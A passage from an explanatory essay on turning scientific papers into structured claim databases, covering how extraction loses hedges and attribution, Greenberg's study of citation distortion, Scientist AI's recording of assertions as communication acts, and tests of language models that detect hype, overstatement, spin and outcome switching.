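| Medical papers | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 46.96 | 81.76 | 94.13 | 74% |
| Medical papers | Mistral Small | 48.31 | 90.20 | 94.59 | 91% |
| Physics abstracts | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 34.19 | 92.97 | 95.30 | 96% |
| Physics papers | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.48 | 83.51 | 90.72 | 83% |
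| Physics papers | Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 52.23 | 79.04 | 89.69 | 72% |

The share ranges from 75 to 96 per cent across the models for abstracts and from 72 to 91 per cent for full papers. The project's headline figure of about 95 per cent seems to come from comparing the scores directly, which credits the units with answers that a model would have got right without them. The spread between models is hard to interpret for full papers, because each model answered questions from units it had written itself. Gemini's 74 per cent could reflect poor extraction or poor reading of its own units. All these models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably lose less.

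The questions test facts, numbers, definitions and relationships, but mostly not whether a hedge survived. For example, an abstract about knots in proteins uses the word "suggest" when it claims that a particular knot protects its protein from breakdown. The matching question asks what the study suggests, and the correct option is that the knot protects the protein. The wrong options describe different effects, so a model could answer correctly from a unit that had lost the word "suggest". Another question about the same abstract does test certainty to some extent, with a correct option that mentions mechanisms still under investigation and wrong ones that contain "invariably" and "always". But a model can recognise the right option without being able to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. False statements in a unit also don't lower the score unless they lead the model to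 a wrong option. The answer key follows the paper, even one that attributes the Moon's history to a dark matter fluid, so a high score shows agreement with the paper, which may be wrong.

Schuhmann and colleagues also measured how much wording the units share with the originals. The overlap in five-word sequences averaged under 1 per cent for Gemini's units and just under 3 per cent for Qwen's. This overlap measures copying, which has little to do with persuasion. An overstatement can survive complete rewording, and copying a hazard ratio with its confidence interval would raise the overlap without making a unit less neutral. Extraction can also add a little promotion. For example, "a new algorithm" in one mathematics abstract became "a novel algorithm" in the context summary of the paper's Knowledge Unit.

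Christoph Schuhmann, who conceived Project Alexandria, worked with new partners on a much larger follow-up, *OSSAS (Open Source Summaries at Scale)* (Schuhmann, Singh and colleagues, 2025). They collected about 100 million papers and released structured summaries of the first 100,000. The summary form requires an entry for limitations and has space for evidence both for and against each claim. It also has space for what is novel and significant about the paper, which encourages summaries to repeat the authors' promotional claims. Models answered between 59 and 75 per cent of questions correctly from their own summaries, but the post gives no scores for answering with no text or with the full paper, so the loss is unknown. The team warns that summaries may still contain errors in sample sizes, effect sizes and confidence intervals, which a reader would need in order to challenge a claim such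 as "as effective as".

Comparing records with an expert's version is a harder test than multiple choice. Sbodio and colleagues had specialists correct small knowledge graphs for passages about radiation damage in materials, then compared what six openly available language models extracted from 111 of the passages. They scored each attempt by how much work it would take to fix:

distance = cost of correcting the extracted graph / (cost of deleting it + cost of building the experts' graph from nothing)

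A distance of 0 means the two graphs are identical. With worked examples in the prompt, the best set-up came within 0.1 of the experts' graph on 45.9 per cent of passages. For a distance within 0.2, the best figure was 67.6 per cent. Without worked examples, the best figures fell to 15.3 and 36.0 per cent. Fourteen of the 111 passages contained nothing relevant, so a program that never extracted anything would presumably score 12.6 per cent. Several set-ups without examples scored exactly that.

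These results look much worse than Alexandria's, partly because the scoring counts synonyms as errors and penalises correct information that the passage only implies. The six models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may well do better. But a simulation of radiation damage needs the right energy for the right defect in the right metal, and a record good enough to answer a four-option multiple-choice question could still be useless for that.

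Martin-Boyle and colleagues say that no collection of papers exists in which people have listed every separate prose claim, so they adapted two partial ones to test PaperTrail. Its precision was 0.69 and its recall 0.62 on 50 paragraphs for which an older language model had written the reference claims. On 50 biomedical abstracts with human labels, the figures were 0.63 and 0.88. The low precision is partly an artefact, because PaperTrail splits a sentence into several claims where the annotators had marked the whole sentence as one. Martin-Boyle and colleagues inspected the unmatched claims and found most of them valid. They also relied on a kind of similarity score that can be high even for a scrambled abstract, although they used a different model and a strict threshold of 0.9.

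### Abstract or full text

Even a perfect extractor would reproduce whatever its source text emphasises, and many systems read only abstracts. Karimov and colleagues chose abstracts because they are summaries curated by the papers' own authors. AskChem uses a fast extractor for abstracts and a slower one for full papers. Yan and colleagues note that the slower one picks up hypotheses, limitations and surprising findings that abstracts often leave out.

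Abstracts also seem to state results more firmly than discussion sections do. For *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) asked a language model, GPT-OSS 120B, to rate how strongly articles from eight journals of the publisher MDPI claimed their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. About 14,000 articles had ratings for all three. In six of the journals, which covered subjects from electronics to healthcare, the discussion made the weakest claim. The abstract made the strongest claim in some of these, such as the healthcare and chemistry journals, and the conclusion did in others. In the humanities and social science journals, the three sections were about equally firm.

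So a database built from the abstracts of healthcare papers would probably contain bolder claims than one built from their discussion sections, even if the extractor made no mistakes. Taking claims from conclusions would not solve this, and the astronomy prompt that ranks conclusions first may make it worse. The evidence comes from only one publisher and one model, and Thelwall did not compare the ratings with human judgements, reasoning that what matters here is how a language model reads the text. The model also rated all three sections in a single reply, so a general association between discussions and caution may have influenced its ratings.

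Projects still use abstracts because they are cheap to process and usually free to read. Karimov and colleagues estimate that extracting claims from 80,144 abstracts costs about 40 dollars. The median document in the OSSAS training set is 45,000 characters long, perhaps thirty times the length of an abstract. Many full papers are also behind a paywall.

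## Should a claim be stored as a fact or as something its authors said?

An extractor can store a claim as a fact, "X causes Y", or as an assertion, "these authors, on this date, asserted that X causes Y". If the authors were wrong, the first record is false but the second is still true. However, the second record doesn't establish whether X causes Y, which is usually what the reader wanted to know.

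### A dark matter model of the Moon

In 2007 H. Pan posted a paper proposing that a "dark matter field fluid" explains how the Moon's orbit has changed. The standard explanation is tidal friction. The Moon raises tides on the Earth, which slow the Earth's rotation and push the Moon outward. In the abstract, Pan reports that the new model agrees very well with the current behaviour of the Earth and Moon, and that the history it describes agrees with geological and fossil evidence. Pan gives the Moon's closest distance as about 259,000 km, 4.5 billion years ago, compared with about 384,000 km today.

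Schuhmann and colleagues use this abstract to illustrate their Knowledge Units. The unit has an entry called "Earth-Moon System", which contains these lines among others:

- evolution described by: Dark Matter Field Fluid Model
- evolution pattern agrees with: Geological Evidence, Fossil Evidence
- closest distance 4.5 billion years ago: 259000 km

In the abstract, the model's history agrees with the evidence, but the unit presents that agreement as a property of the Earth and Moon themselves. The distance has lost even more context, because Pan derived it from the model and nobody measured it. It is only as reliable as the model, yet the unit presents it as it would a measurement.

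Another result in the same unit is clearly marked as a prediction, because it is in a separate entry for the dark matter model, with the relation "predicts slowing rotation of" and Mars as the object. Whether a result looks like a prediction or a fact therefore depends on which entry the language model happened to put it under. The unit's context summary mentions the dark matter model, so someone who reads the whole unit will probably understand where the distance came from, but someone who searches thousands of units for facts about the Moon may see only the number.

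Schuhmann and colleagues suggest embedding each paper's permanent identifier in the extracted facts, mainly so that authors get credit. They also suggest that people could correct errors in the units by editing them, as on Wikipedia. That works when the extractor has invented a number, but here it copied the number correctly and the model behind the number is doubtful. Substituting the accepted distance would create a record that no longer matched its source, while keeping the original would leave a doubtful distance among the facts. Storing the claim as "Pan calculated 259,000 km from the dark matter field fluid model" avoids this problem. It shouldn't hurt the project's copyright argument either, since it is also a fact that Pan calculated this.

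### How "was reported to be" becomes "is"

Scientists drop the speaker too, though usually more slowly. Latour and Woolgar, in *An Anthropologist Visits the Laboratory*, a chapter of their book *Laboratory Life* (1979), studied a hormone laboratory much as an anthropologist might study an unfamiliar community. They sorted the scientists' statements into five types:

| Type | Kind of statement |
|---|---|
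| 5 | something so familiar that nobody bothers to write it down |
| 4 | a plain statement that A has a certain relationship with B, common in textbooks |
| 3 | the same statement with a qualifier such as "was reported to be", often with a reference or date |
| 2 | a claim that comes with remarks about how good the evidence is |
| 1 | a conjecture |

Latour and Woolgar call the qualifiers modalities. "The structure of GH.RH was reported to be X" is a type 3 statement. Removing its modality gives "The structure of GH.RH is X", a type 4 statement. In their account, the scientists tried to persuade colleagues to repeat their claims without the modalities, preferably while citing the paper.

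A triple that doesn't record who made the claim has the form of a type 4 statement. An extractor that produces one from a new paper presents the claim as established fact before its authors have persuaded their colleagues. A plain statement is therefore not necessarily neutral. Latour and Woolgar write that "readers are only fully convinced when all sources of persuasion seem to have disappeared", and a filter that removes those sources can make a claim more convincing.

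Recording who made a claim can strengthen it as well as weaken it. Latour and Woolgar point out that a reference can remind readers that fallible people produced a result, but can also lend weight to what would otherwise look like a bare assertion. For example, the name of a famous laboratory might make a record more persuasive than the triple alone.

Dropping modalities is often reasonable, because nobody can repeat every experiment they rely on. One of the laboratory's papers, on a synthetic hormone, received 62 citations from 53 papers. Latour and Woolgar found that 31 borrowed its conclusion as a fact, while only four papers used new data to confirm it. Readers can accept the description in *Laboratory Life* of how the wording changes without accepting that scientists construct facts rather than discover them, which some people take to be the book's argument.

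The danger is that a claim's wording can change without any new evidence. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traced one claim through 242 papers. The claim was that muscle fibres in patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, produce β amyloid, a protein best known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. Greenberg identified four highly cited papers with data supporting the claim and six with data that weakened or refuted it. Three of the six, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy contains thousands. The four supportive papers received 94 per cent of the citations to these ten.

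One paper proposed that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it to support the statement that the deposits precede other damage. Greenberg calls this change from hypothesis to fact citation transmutation. In all, 27 papers presented the idea that the protein accumulates first, as a hypothesis, a likelihood or a fact. They supported it with 37 citations, nine of which led to papers with no statement about the timing.

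Other authors changed a result's meaning when they cited it. One team had found none of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited this as confirmation of the claim, and over the next ten years these citations grew into 7,848 supportive citation chains. Greenberg studied what people believed and cited, not whether the claim was true, and acknowledges that readers may reasonably interpret some of the statements differently.

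If a database didn't record who made each claim, merging the matching claims from the 27 papers would leave one fact with no sign of how it arose. Counting them instead would make a hypothesis that authors had repeated to one another look like a finding that many teams had made. If the database recorded speakers, dates and citations, a reader could trace the statement back to "may represent early changes". *Micropublications* (2014) proposes a format for this, partly in response to Greenberg's work. The format links each claim to the statements, data and methods that are supposed to support it, so that a reader can see the grounds on which it was made. Nanopublications can also record where a claim came from, but they still assert the claim itself.

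To judge how much weight to give the 27 attributed statements, a reader also needs to know why each author made the statement and whether they would have made it even if it were false.

### Scientist AI's data conversion

Bengio and colleagues want an AI to work this out for itself. Their proposed Scientist AI estimates how probable a statement is, given its training data. The data must consist of statements that are definitely true or false. "Hello!" is neither, but "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" is true if Bengio said it. Before training, a process that they call epistemic contextualization turns every source into records of two kinds:

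- A factual observation is a directly measured value, the output of a computation that somebody has run, or a proven statement.
- A communication act is a record that a named person or organisation uttered something, with the source, venue and time.

By default, the training data records statements from ordinary sources as communication acts. For example, the Flat Earth Society asserts on its website that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. The training data would record that the society asserted this in 2025, which is true. The system must then estimate the probability that the assertion itself is true, which should be negligible because it conflicts with so much of the other data.

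To make that judgement, the system treats "X is true" as a latent variable, which nobody observes directly but which may help explain the observations. Whenever the data show that somebody asserted X, the part of the system that proposes explanations must include "X is true" as a candidate. It can add others, such as "the author wanted the grant". The system therefore uses plain factual syntax both to record measurements, computations and proofs and to express hypotheses whose truth it has to estimate. "The Moon was never closer than 259,000 km" could appear inside Scientist AI in exactly those words, but as a hypothesis with a probability attached.

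Under these rules, most of a scientific paper becomes a set of communication acts, including any theory that nearly every scientist accepts. Numbers are harder to classify. If the system calculates velsomine's 0.6-point benefit from the patients' raw scores, the result is the output of a computation. If it reads the same figure in an abstract, it has observed only that the authors reported it. But Bengio and colleagues also expect the factual data to include observations from medical studies, which most people can access only through papers. They also list "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, although astronomers had to infer it from many observations. Somebody has to decide when the evidence is good enough for a statement to count as verified, and authors have an incentive to want their own conclusions included.

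Bengio and colleagues specify what the conversion must achieve but have no completed algorithm for it. They expect rare errors and suggest handling them with quality checks on the data and more cautious predictions. Storing an overstatement as a factual observation would be one of the worse errors, because the system takes its observations as true. It would treat the overstatement as certain, whereas it would treat the same sentence stored as a communication act only as evidence.

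### Two papers that assert the same thing

A calculation with invented numbers shows how an assertion can count as evidence. Let X be the claim "velsomine improves sleep", and suppose we give X a probability of 20 per cent before reading anything. Two papers then assert X.

A team with no stake in the drug would assert X with probability 0.8 if X is true and 0.1 if it is false. A team with a strong incentive, perhaps because the manufacturer pays for its research, would assert X with probability 0.95 if X is true and 0.6 if it is false, because it can usually find some favourable outcome to report. We don't know which kind of team wrote either paper, so we treat the two kinds as equally likely. On average, a team asserts X with probability 0.875 if X is true and 0.35 if it is false.

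Bayes' rule gives the updated odds:

new odds of X = old odds × P(both assert X, if X is true) / P(both assert X, if X is false)

The old odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If the two teams are independent and each has its own incentives, the new odds are 0.25 × (0.875/0.35)², or about 1.56, a probability of 61 per cent.

Now suppose that both teams depend on the same sponsor, so either both have the incentive or neither does. The chance that both assert X is (0.8² + 0.95²)/2, or 0.771, if X is true, and (0.1² + 0.6²)/2, or 0.185, if it is false. The probability of X is then only 51 per cent, because one hidden incentive could explain both papers.

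| What we assume about the two papers | Probability of X |
|---|---|
| Independent teams, neither with an incentive | 94% |
| Independent teams, each of which may have an incentive | 61% |
| Teams with the same sponsor, which may give both an incentive | 51% |
| The second paper only repeats the first paper's data and claim | 38% |

The last row describes a realistic case. In Greenberg's study, the four influential papers with supportive data all came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other.

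A database of bare facts would store X as true in every row. A database of attributed assertions would let a reader do the calculation, but only a reader who knows about the sponsor or the shared data could choose the right row. Bengio and colleagues therefore attach details of the source to each communication act, so that the system can learn which sources are reliable. The system would also have to learn probabilities like 0.1 and 0.6 from data, which is much harder than inventing them for an example.

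### Objections to the conversion

One objection is that most text outside mathematics and the formal sciences consists of assertions. In a field with few direct measurements, the system would receive thousands of records of the form "A asserted X" and hardly any plain factual statements. If someone asked it whether X is true, it might only estimate whether people would say so.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the system gets practice even in such fields, because it has to assign a probability to "X is true" whenever someone asserts X. They also expect factual explanations to prevail because they are simpler. If a compound has a certain property, that one fact can explain what many researchers wrote about it in different languages and years. An explanation based only on the researchers' statements would have to account for each one separately.

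That is plausible when the researchers looked at the compound independently. But a shared mistake is also a simple explanation. If authors in this field repeat what the main review articles say, that would explain many of the statements about β amyloid even if the claim were false. In Greenberg's network, 95 per cent of all citation chains passed through four reviews by a single research group. A good model could still find the right explanation, but it would need a record of who had cited whom and would have to give proper weight to the rarely cited data against the claim.

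Bengio and colleagues present the success of factual explanations as an assumption that developers should test. They suggest giving the system pairs of otherwise identical questions, one asking whether a statement is true and the other whether somebody asserted it. They would also check that its answers stay consistent across paraphrases and translations of a statement, and that it doesn't give high probabilities to two statements that contradict each other.

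Some claims, such as "torture is wrong", may have no definite truth value. Scientific papers also contain plenty of evaluations, such as "groundbreaking". Bengio and colleagues' argument for accuracy covers only claims with a definite truth value, but they reply that the record "agent A said 'torture is wrong'" is definitely true or false whatever one thinks about ethics. If hype is recorded the same way, nobody has to decide whether the velsomine trial really was groundbreaking.

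A more basic difficulty is that the system can't explain assertions without a model of the people who make them. The velsomine calculation used the teams' incentives to estimate whether the drug works, but the teams' assertions are also evidence about their incentives. When the teams share a sponsor, the probability that they had an incentive rises from 50 to 78 per cent once both papers have asserted X. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can observe intentions and beliefs directly, so the system can only infer how probable they are.

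They accept this, because Scientist AI's safety is supposed to come from having no goals of its own, not from knowing little about people.

### Labels for stance and attitude

A less ambitious approach keeps the speaker and puts part of what the wording conveyed into labelled fields. *Reading Between the Citations* (Ding, Rodríguez Méndez and Omran, 2026) does this for citations. Where most knowledge graphs record only that paper A cites paper B, it turns each citation into a claim with its own record, which contains the citing paper, the cited paper, a sentence stating the claim, and labels for stance and attitude. Stance records whether the citing authors criticise the earlier work, adopt it, use it as a benchmark or mention it neutrally, and a record can have more than one of the first three labels. Attitude is positive, negative or neutral. The two are separate because authors who compare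 their method with an older one may praise the older one, disparage it or just give the scores.

The test collection has 127 papers on teaching computers to label the points in a three-dimensional scan, for example as parts of a wall or a chair. For each pair of papers, a program collects every paragraph in which one cites the other. A language model, Qwen3-Max, then writes the claims and assigns their labels. The result is a network of 8,260 claims. About half have the neutral label, 2,489 are benchmarks, 1,474 are adoptions and 723 are critiques. A reader can list every recorded criticism of a method with one query, which would be impossible if the links had no labels.

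The labels seem fairly accurate, at least in this field. One of the authors labelled 150 passages by hand and compared the results with the model's. On the same scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), agreement was between 0.81 and 0.90 for the four stances and 0.74 for attitude. Both worked from the same instructions, so two people who interpreted the categories for themselves might agree less. The model also labelled as positive 16 of the 74 passages that the annotator considered neutral in attitude, so a database built this way will contain slightly more praise than the papers do.

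The network would have recorded some of the distortions in Greenberg's study without correcting them. Some authors cited the team that had found almost no β amyloid as confirming the claim. The correct label for those citations would have been "adoption", because that is how the authors were using the paper. Somebody would still have to compare each citation with the original to discover the misrepresentation. A critical paper that nobody cites would receive no labels.

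Ding and colleagues' labels also describe how authors regard other people's papers, not how sure they are of their own findings. A similar record for findings could have one field for certainty and another for the basis of the claim. Pan's distance would be recorded as an unhedged claim based on a model calculation, and Pan's remark that tidal friction "may not be the primary cause" as a tentative one. A program could then search for claims that a paper states as fact but supports only by citing a hypothesis. Greenberg found such cases by reading the papers. The search would need accurate certainty labels, which may be hard to get, since Verma and colleagues' annotators often disagreed even about which relation a sentence expressed.

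## Can software detect spin and hype?

The velsomine sentence has at least three faults, and a program needs different information to find each one. It can recognise "groundbreaking" as hype by comparing the word with the rest of the sentence. It must compare the claim with the paper's evidence to recognise "restores healthy sleep in adults" as an overstatement. It must compare the paper with the trial's registration to discover that the investigators had planned to judge the drug by sleep time.

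### Hype

Batalo and colleagues wrote guidelines for human annotators and then tested whether programs could reproduce the annotators' decisions. They took 11 adjectives that emphasise novelty, such as "novel", "unique" and "revolutionary", and drew 50 sentences for each from grant abstracts of the US National Institutes of Health. Three researchers then judged the 550 adjectives in six steps:

1. If the adjective makes no positive value judgement, it isn't hype. "First" in "the first step" only gives a position, but "the first method to" is a boast and goes on to the next steps.
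2. If the adjective is hyperbolic, it is hype. This covers "revolutionary", "groundbreaking", "unprecedented" and "unparalleled".
3. If the sentence would mean much the same without the adjective, it is hype, as in "we developed innovative technologies". So is a redundant adjective, as when somebody discovers a "novel" gene. But the adjective isn't hype if the sentence gives a reason for it, such as the absence of earlier research.
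4. If another word strengthens the adjective, as in "truly novel", it is hype.
5. If the adjective is joined to other promotional adjectives, as in "innovative and creative leader", it is hype.
6. In doubtful cases, the tone of the whole sentence decides.

The three annotators initially disagreed about 119 of the 550 sentences. Agreement between pairs of them, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), ranged from 0.60 to 0.78. After discussion they settled 106 of the disputed sentences and discarded the other 13, which raised kappa to between 0.94 and 0.98. Because the higher figures depend on that discussion, three new annotators working alone would probably agree about as well as these three did at first. "Emerging" and "latest" were the hardest words to classify, since a conference may use "latest findings" to promote itself or just to describe its programme.

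Of the remaining 537 adjectives, 392 were hype. All uses of the four hyperbolic words were hype, as were 82 per cent of the uses of "innovative", 36 per cent of "novel" and 34 per cent of "first".

Batalo and colleagues set aside a fifth of the sentences for testing. The best program was BERT, a small language model they had fine-tuned (trained further) on the other sentences, with an accuracy of 0.861. GPT-4o mini, which received only a short definition of hype, scored 0.833, and a fourth researcher who hadn't seen the guidelines scored 0.824. Labelling every sentence as hype would have scored 0.731.

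BERT got only four more sentences right than the human researcher, in a test of about 108. Six of the eight hype sentences that the researcher missed contained "latest", so the researcher lost marks partly for not knowing a convention that the annotators had agreed among themselves. Based on the published counts, a program that ignored context and always gave each adjective its most common label would label 422 of the 537 sentences correctly, or 79 per cent. Most of BERT's success could therefore come from recognising the adjective, with a modest gain from reading the rest of the sentence.

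A discovery that really was revolutionary is a hard case for any such rule. One annotator looked for sentences that justified their hyperbolic words, but the group decided to follow the guideline and labelled all 50 uses of "revolutionary" as hype. The researcher without guidelines accepted one of them as ordinary description. Batalo and colleagues accept the word for penicillin but add that even an accurate "revolutionary" may be promotional, because it gives readers a verdict instead of letting them judge the research.

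They also point out that nobody can know whether a discovery is revolutionary until its effects on the field are visible. To detect hype, a program would therefore need information about both the history of the field and the date of the sentence. In a history of medicine, "revolutionary" is a judgement about penicillin that readers can check, so deleting it would remove a true statement. In a grant application for a new antibiotic, the word is a prediction by someone seeking funding, and very little would be lost by deleting it.

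The test also covers only a small part of promotional language. The 11 adjectives come from a list of 140 that researchers found in grant abstracts, and the other groups on the list promote qualities such as rigour, scale and usefulness. Nouns, verbs and adverbs can be promotional too, but a program trained on these sentences is not trained to detect phrases such as "a breakthrough in sleep medicine".

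### Overstatement

An overstatement may contain no promotional words, so a program has to look at the evidence. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for machine learning papers. The researchers collected 872 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS, two large conferences that publish many of their peer reviews, and used only papers whose reviewers had all given the same overall score.

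Eight language models did most of the annotation. By majority vote, they picked out 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions, leaving out background and descriptions of other people's work. They then selected the passages, tables and figures in the rest of the paper that were relevant to each claim. Each model then scored each claim from 0 (well supported) to 1 (clearly overstated). It did this once from the paper alone and again with each peer review added, because reviewers often notice when the experiments are too limited for the conclusion. Adding the reviews made the models slightly stricter, raising 51 per cent of the scores and lowering 33 per cent, with an average change of 0.028.

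The scores therefore come from a group of language models, and their value depends on how well they match human judgement. Two evaluators with PhD-level knowledge of the field each rated 30 claims on a five-point scale. Their ratings agreed with the automatic scores at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62, on a scale similar to kappa's. James and colleagues call this agreement substantial. It suggests that the scores reflect what people recognise as overstatement, but with so few ratings the true agreement could be noticeably higher or lower.

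James and colleagues then used the scores to train smaller models. The best, a version of Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters, reached a concordance of 0.578 with the average score of the eight annotating models. Concordance is 1 only if two sets of scores are identical, so a model that ranks the claims correctly but scores them all too high gets less than 1. GPT-5-mini reached 0.493 without special training. The trained model's scores were off by 0.15 on average, so it can probably distinguish a gross overstatement from a careful claim, but its ranking of two similar claims is unreliable.

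James and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which they wrote several versions of one claim from a study, without changing the evidence, and had the trained model score them. The study looked at how a language model's numerical representations of sentences move during training. A version that claimed to "formally prove" that the representations converge on a central point scored 0.85, because the study had observed this trend but not proved it. A version that said the observations "suggest" that this movement is one of several processes scored 0.1.

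The scores therefore respond to wording, as they should. It would be just as useful to keep the wording the same and weaken the evidence. A model that had only learned to penalize "prove" and accept "suggest" would pass the published test but fail this one. It would also fail to flag the claim that velsomine "may reduce dependence on sedatives", which is properly hedged but has no data behind it.

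Even a perfect system of this kind would check a claim only against the evidence that the authors chose to report. If a team ran ten experiments and described only the two that worked, its claims could match the reported evidence exactly.

### The kinds of spin

Medical researchers usually sort spin into three groups. Lazarus, Haneef and colleagues (2015), in *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies*, give a full list of strategies for studies that assess a treatment without assigning patients to it at random:

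| Group | Strategies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading reporting | playing down harms; selective reporting; describing the design as stronger than it was; hype; ignoring limitations; citing only studies that agree | An abstract calls a change of drug "well tolerated", although 45 of 116 patients had adverse events and 13 stopped treatment because of them |
| Inadequate interpretation | claiming a benefit, equivalence or safety from a nonsignificant result; claiming a difference without testing for it; causal language the design can't support; treating statistical significance as clinical importance | An abstract says that a drug "resulted in complete resolution" of an eye disease, after a study of 10 patients before and after treatment |
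| Inadequate extrapolation | extending the result to other patients, treatments or outcomes; recommending the treatment for clinical practice | A study of a programme against colorectal cancer suggests that it could affect other cancers and chronic diseases |

The breast cancer abstract's "as effective as" belongs under inadequate interpretation, because it claims equivalence despite a wide confidence interval. Hype is only one of many spin strategies. In 128 abstracts, Lazarus and colleagues found hype in 26 per cent and unjustified causal language in 53 per cent. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* covers 71 trials of treatments for a blood cancer, and reports optimistic language about unfavourable results in 20, emphasis on secondary outcomes in 12 and unsupported claims of equivalence in 5. A program can therefore detect spin well in one collection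 and badly in another just because the collections contain different kinds of spin.

The earliest tools had narrower aims. ExaCT (2010) extracted facts such as sample size from trial reports, and RobotReviewer (2015) estimated how vulnerable a trial's methods were to bias. Koroleva, Kamath and colleagues (2020) describe *DeSpin* as the first tool for detecting spin itself. They fine-tuned language models on labelled examples and divided the work into smaller tasks, such as extracting the outcomes and comparing the planned ones with the reported ones. Newer systems often skip this division and use a general language model to assess the whole abstract.

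Perlis (2025), in *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 Turbo a definition of spin and a list of its categories, and tested it on 60 reference abstracts, scoring each one four times. The model flagged every abstract with spin every time, a sensitivity of 100 per cent. Its specificity, the share of abstracts without spin that it correctly left unflagged, was 91 per cent. Perlis then ran the model on 663 abstracts of trials and meta-analyses from three leading psychiatry journals, and it flagged 296 (44.6 per cent).

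Some of those flags must be false alarms, as Perlis acknowledges. If *p* is the true share of abstracts with spin, then

share flagged = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

With Perlis's figures this is 0.446 = *p* + 0.09 × (1 − *p*), which gives a *p* of about 0.39. About 260 abstracts would then contain spin, and about 36 of the flags would be wrong. The correction assumes that the model was as accurate on psychiatry as on the reference abstracts, which came from an earlier experiment on cancer trials where researchers had rewritten spun abstracts to remove the spin. A cleaned abstract is probably easier to recognise as clean than one written without spin in the first place. If specificity in psychiatry were 80 per cent, *p* would fall to about 0.31.

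With the same specificity, a larger share of flags are wrong where spin is rare. If only 50 of 1,000 abstracts contained spin, the model would flag all 50, but also about 86 of the other 950, so nearly two thirds of its flags would be wrong. An editor could tolerate that, because each flag only prompts a second look. But a filter that automatically rewrote every flagged abstract would alter many that had no spin.

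Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, tested for spin indirectly, by asking a model whether trials had succeeded. They chose 250 cancer trials from seven major journals, each with two groups and one main outcome, and recorded that 146 had succeeded on that outcome and 104 hadn't. They then asked OpenAI's o1 model whether each trial had succeeded, once with only the abstract's conclusions and once with the title and whole abstract. If the model judged a failed trial successful from the conclusions but not from the title and whole abstract, the conclusions probably contained spin.

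This happened in ten trials. Six of the conclusions didn't mention the main outcome. One mentioned an improvement on the main outcome that occurred only in a subgroup of patients, and another mixed better secondary outcomes with the unimproved main outcome without distinguishing them. The other two were false alarms. They stated plainly which treatment had done better, but o1 failed to identify it as the older treatment used for comparison.

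The method gives an editor a concrete reason for each flag, but it probably misses a lot of spin. It flagged fewer than a tenth of the failed trials. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) reports that manual audits have found spin in 47 to 71 per cent of such trials' abstracts, depending on the medical field. The choice of journals and broader definitions of spin may explain part of the gap. But a conclusion can admit that the main outcome failed and still oversell the drug. In that case o1 would answer correctly both times, so the method would miss the spin. The method also works only if the kinds of wording that mislead people also mislead the model. Yun and colleagues found that language models are more susceptible to spin than people, but a model that learned to discount any conclusion without a main outcome would stop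 finding the six clearest cases.

Koechli and colleagues say there is no ground truth for what counts as spin, so they scored the models on how well they classified trials as successful or unsuccessful. The model o1 had an F1 of 0.93 when given the conclusions and 0.97 when given the title and abstract.

A follow-up by the same group, *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* (2026), tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 on the same question. Given the title and abstract, they scored between 0.96 and 0.97, no better than o1. There may be little room for improvement, because the human annotators had to consult the full paper or protocol when an abstract didn't make the main outcome clear.

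The follow-up also tested whether the models' answers came from the abstracts or from prior knowledge of the trials. Given only a paper's identifier, which contains no results, the models were right 63 to 67 per cent of the time. Always answering "successful" would have scored 58 per cent, so prior knowledge seems to have helped a little. The researchers then edited each abstract to reverse its main result. The models' answers matched the edited text in 96 to 99 per cent of cases, so they were based mostly on the abstracts.

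Current models can therefore reliably identify whether a trial succeeded if the abstract reports this. This is a necessary step in detecting spin, but the follow-up didn't test whether the models can detect misleading conclusions. Success on the outcome named in the abstract also doesn't show that it was the outcome the investigators had planned.

### Outcome switching

*Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* lists several ways a study can switch outcomes: omitting the registered main outcome, adding a new one, demoting a main outcome to a secondary one, promoting a secondary outcome, and changing the time of measurement. To find any of these, a program has to decide whether two descriptions refer to the same outcome, which can be difficult. "Glycaemic control" is a fair description of the outcome in a trial that planned to measure HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average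 blood sugar over recent months. But "systolic BP" is not the same as "blood pressure", because it is only one of the two usual readings.

Ajdovec and colleagues tested small open language models on pairs of this kind, which an earlier team had collected from 3,938 published trial reports and labelled as matching or different. They asked the models, without further training, whether the two outcomes matched and recorded the probability given to "yes". They counted a pair as a match if this probability was above a cut-off, which they chose to maximise the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). This index gives equal weight to matching and different pairs, although only about a fifth of the pairs matched.

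The best result came from a majority vote of three models, which had a precision of 0.758 and a recall of 0.793 on 2,496 test pairs. Recall is another name for sensitivity, and F1 combines it with precision:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives an F1 of 0.78. The accuracy is higher, at 0.90, but a program that called every pair different would have an accuracy of 0.79. Its F1 would be 0 because it would find no matches.

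Suppose a tool for detecting switches raised an alarm whenever the vote classed a pair as different. The published figures imply that it would raise a false alarm for about 21 per cent of matching pairs and miss about 7 per cent of different ones. For a trial with ten faithfully reported outcomes, that would mean about two false alarms on average.

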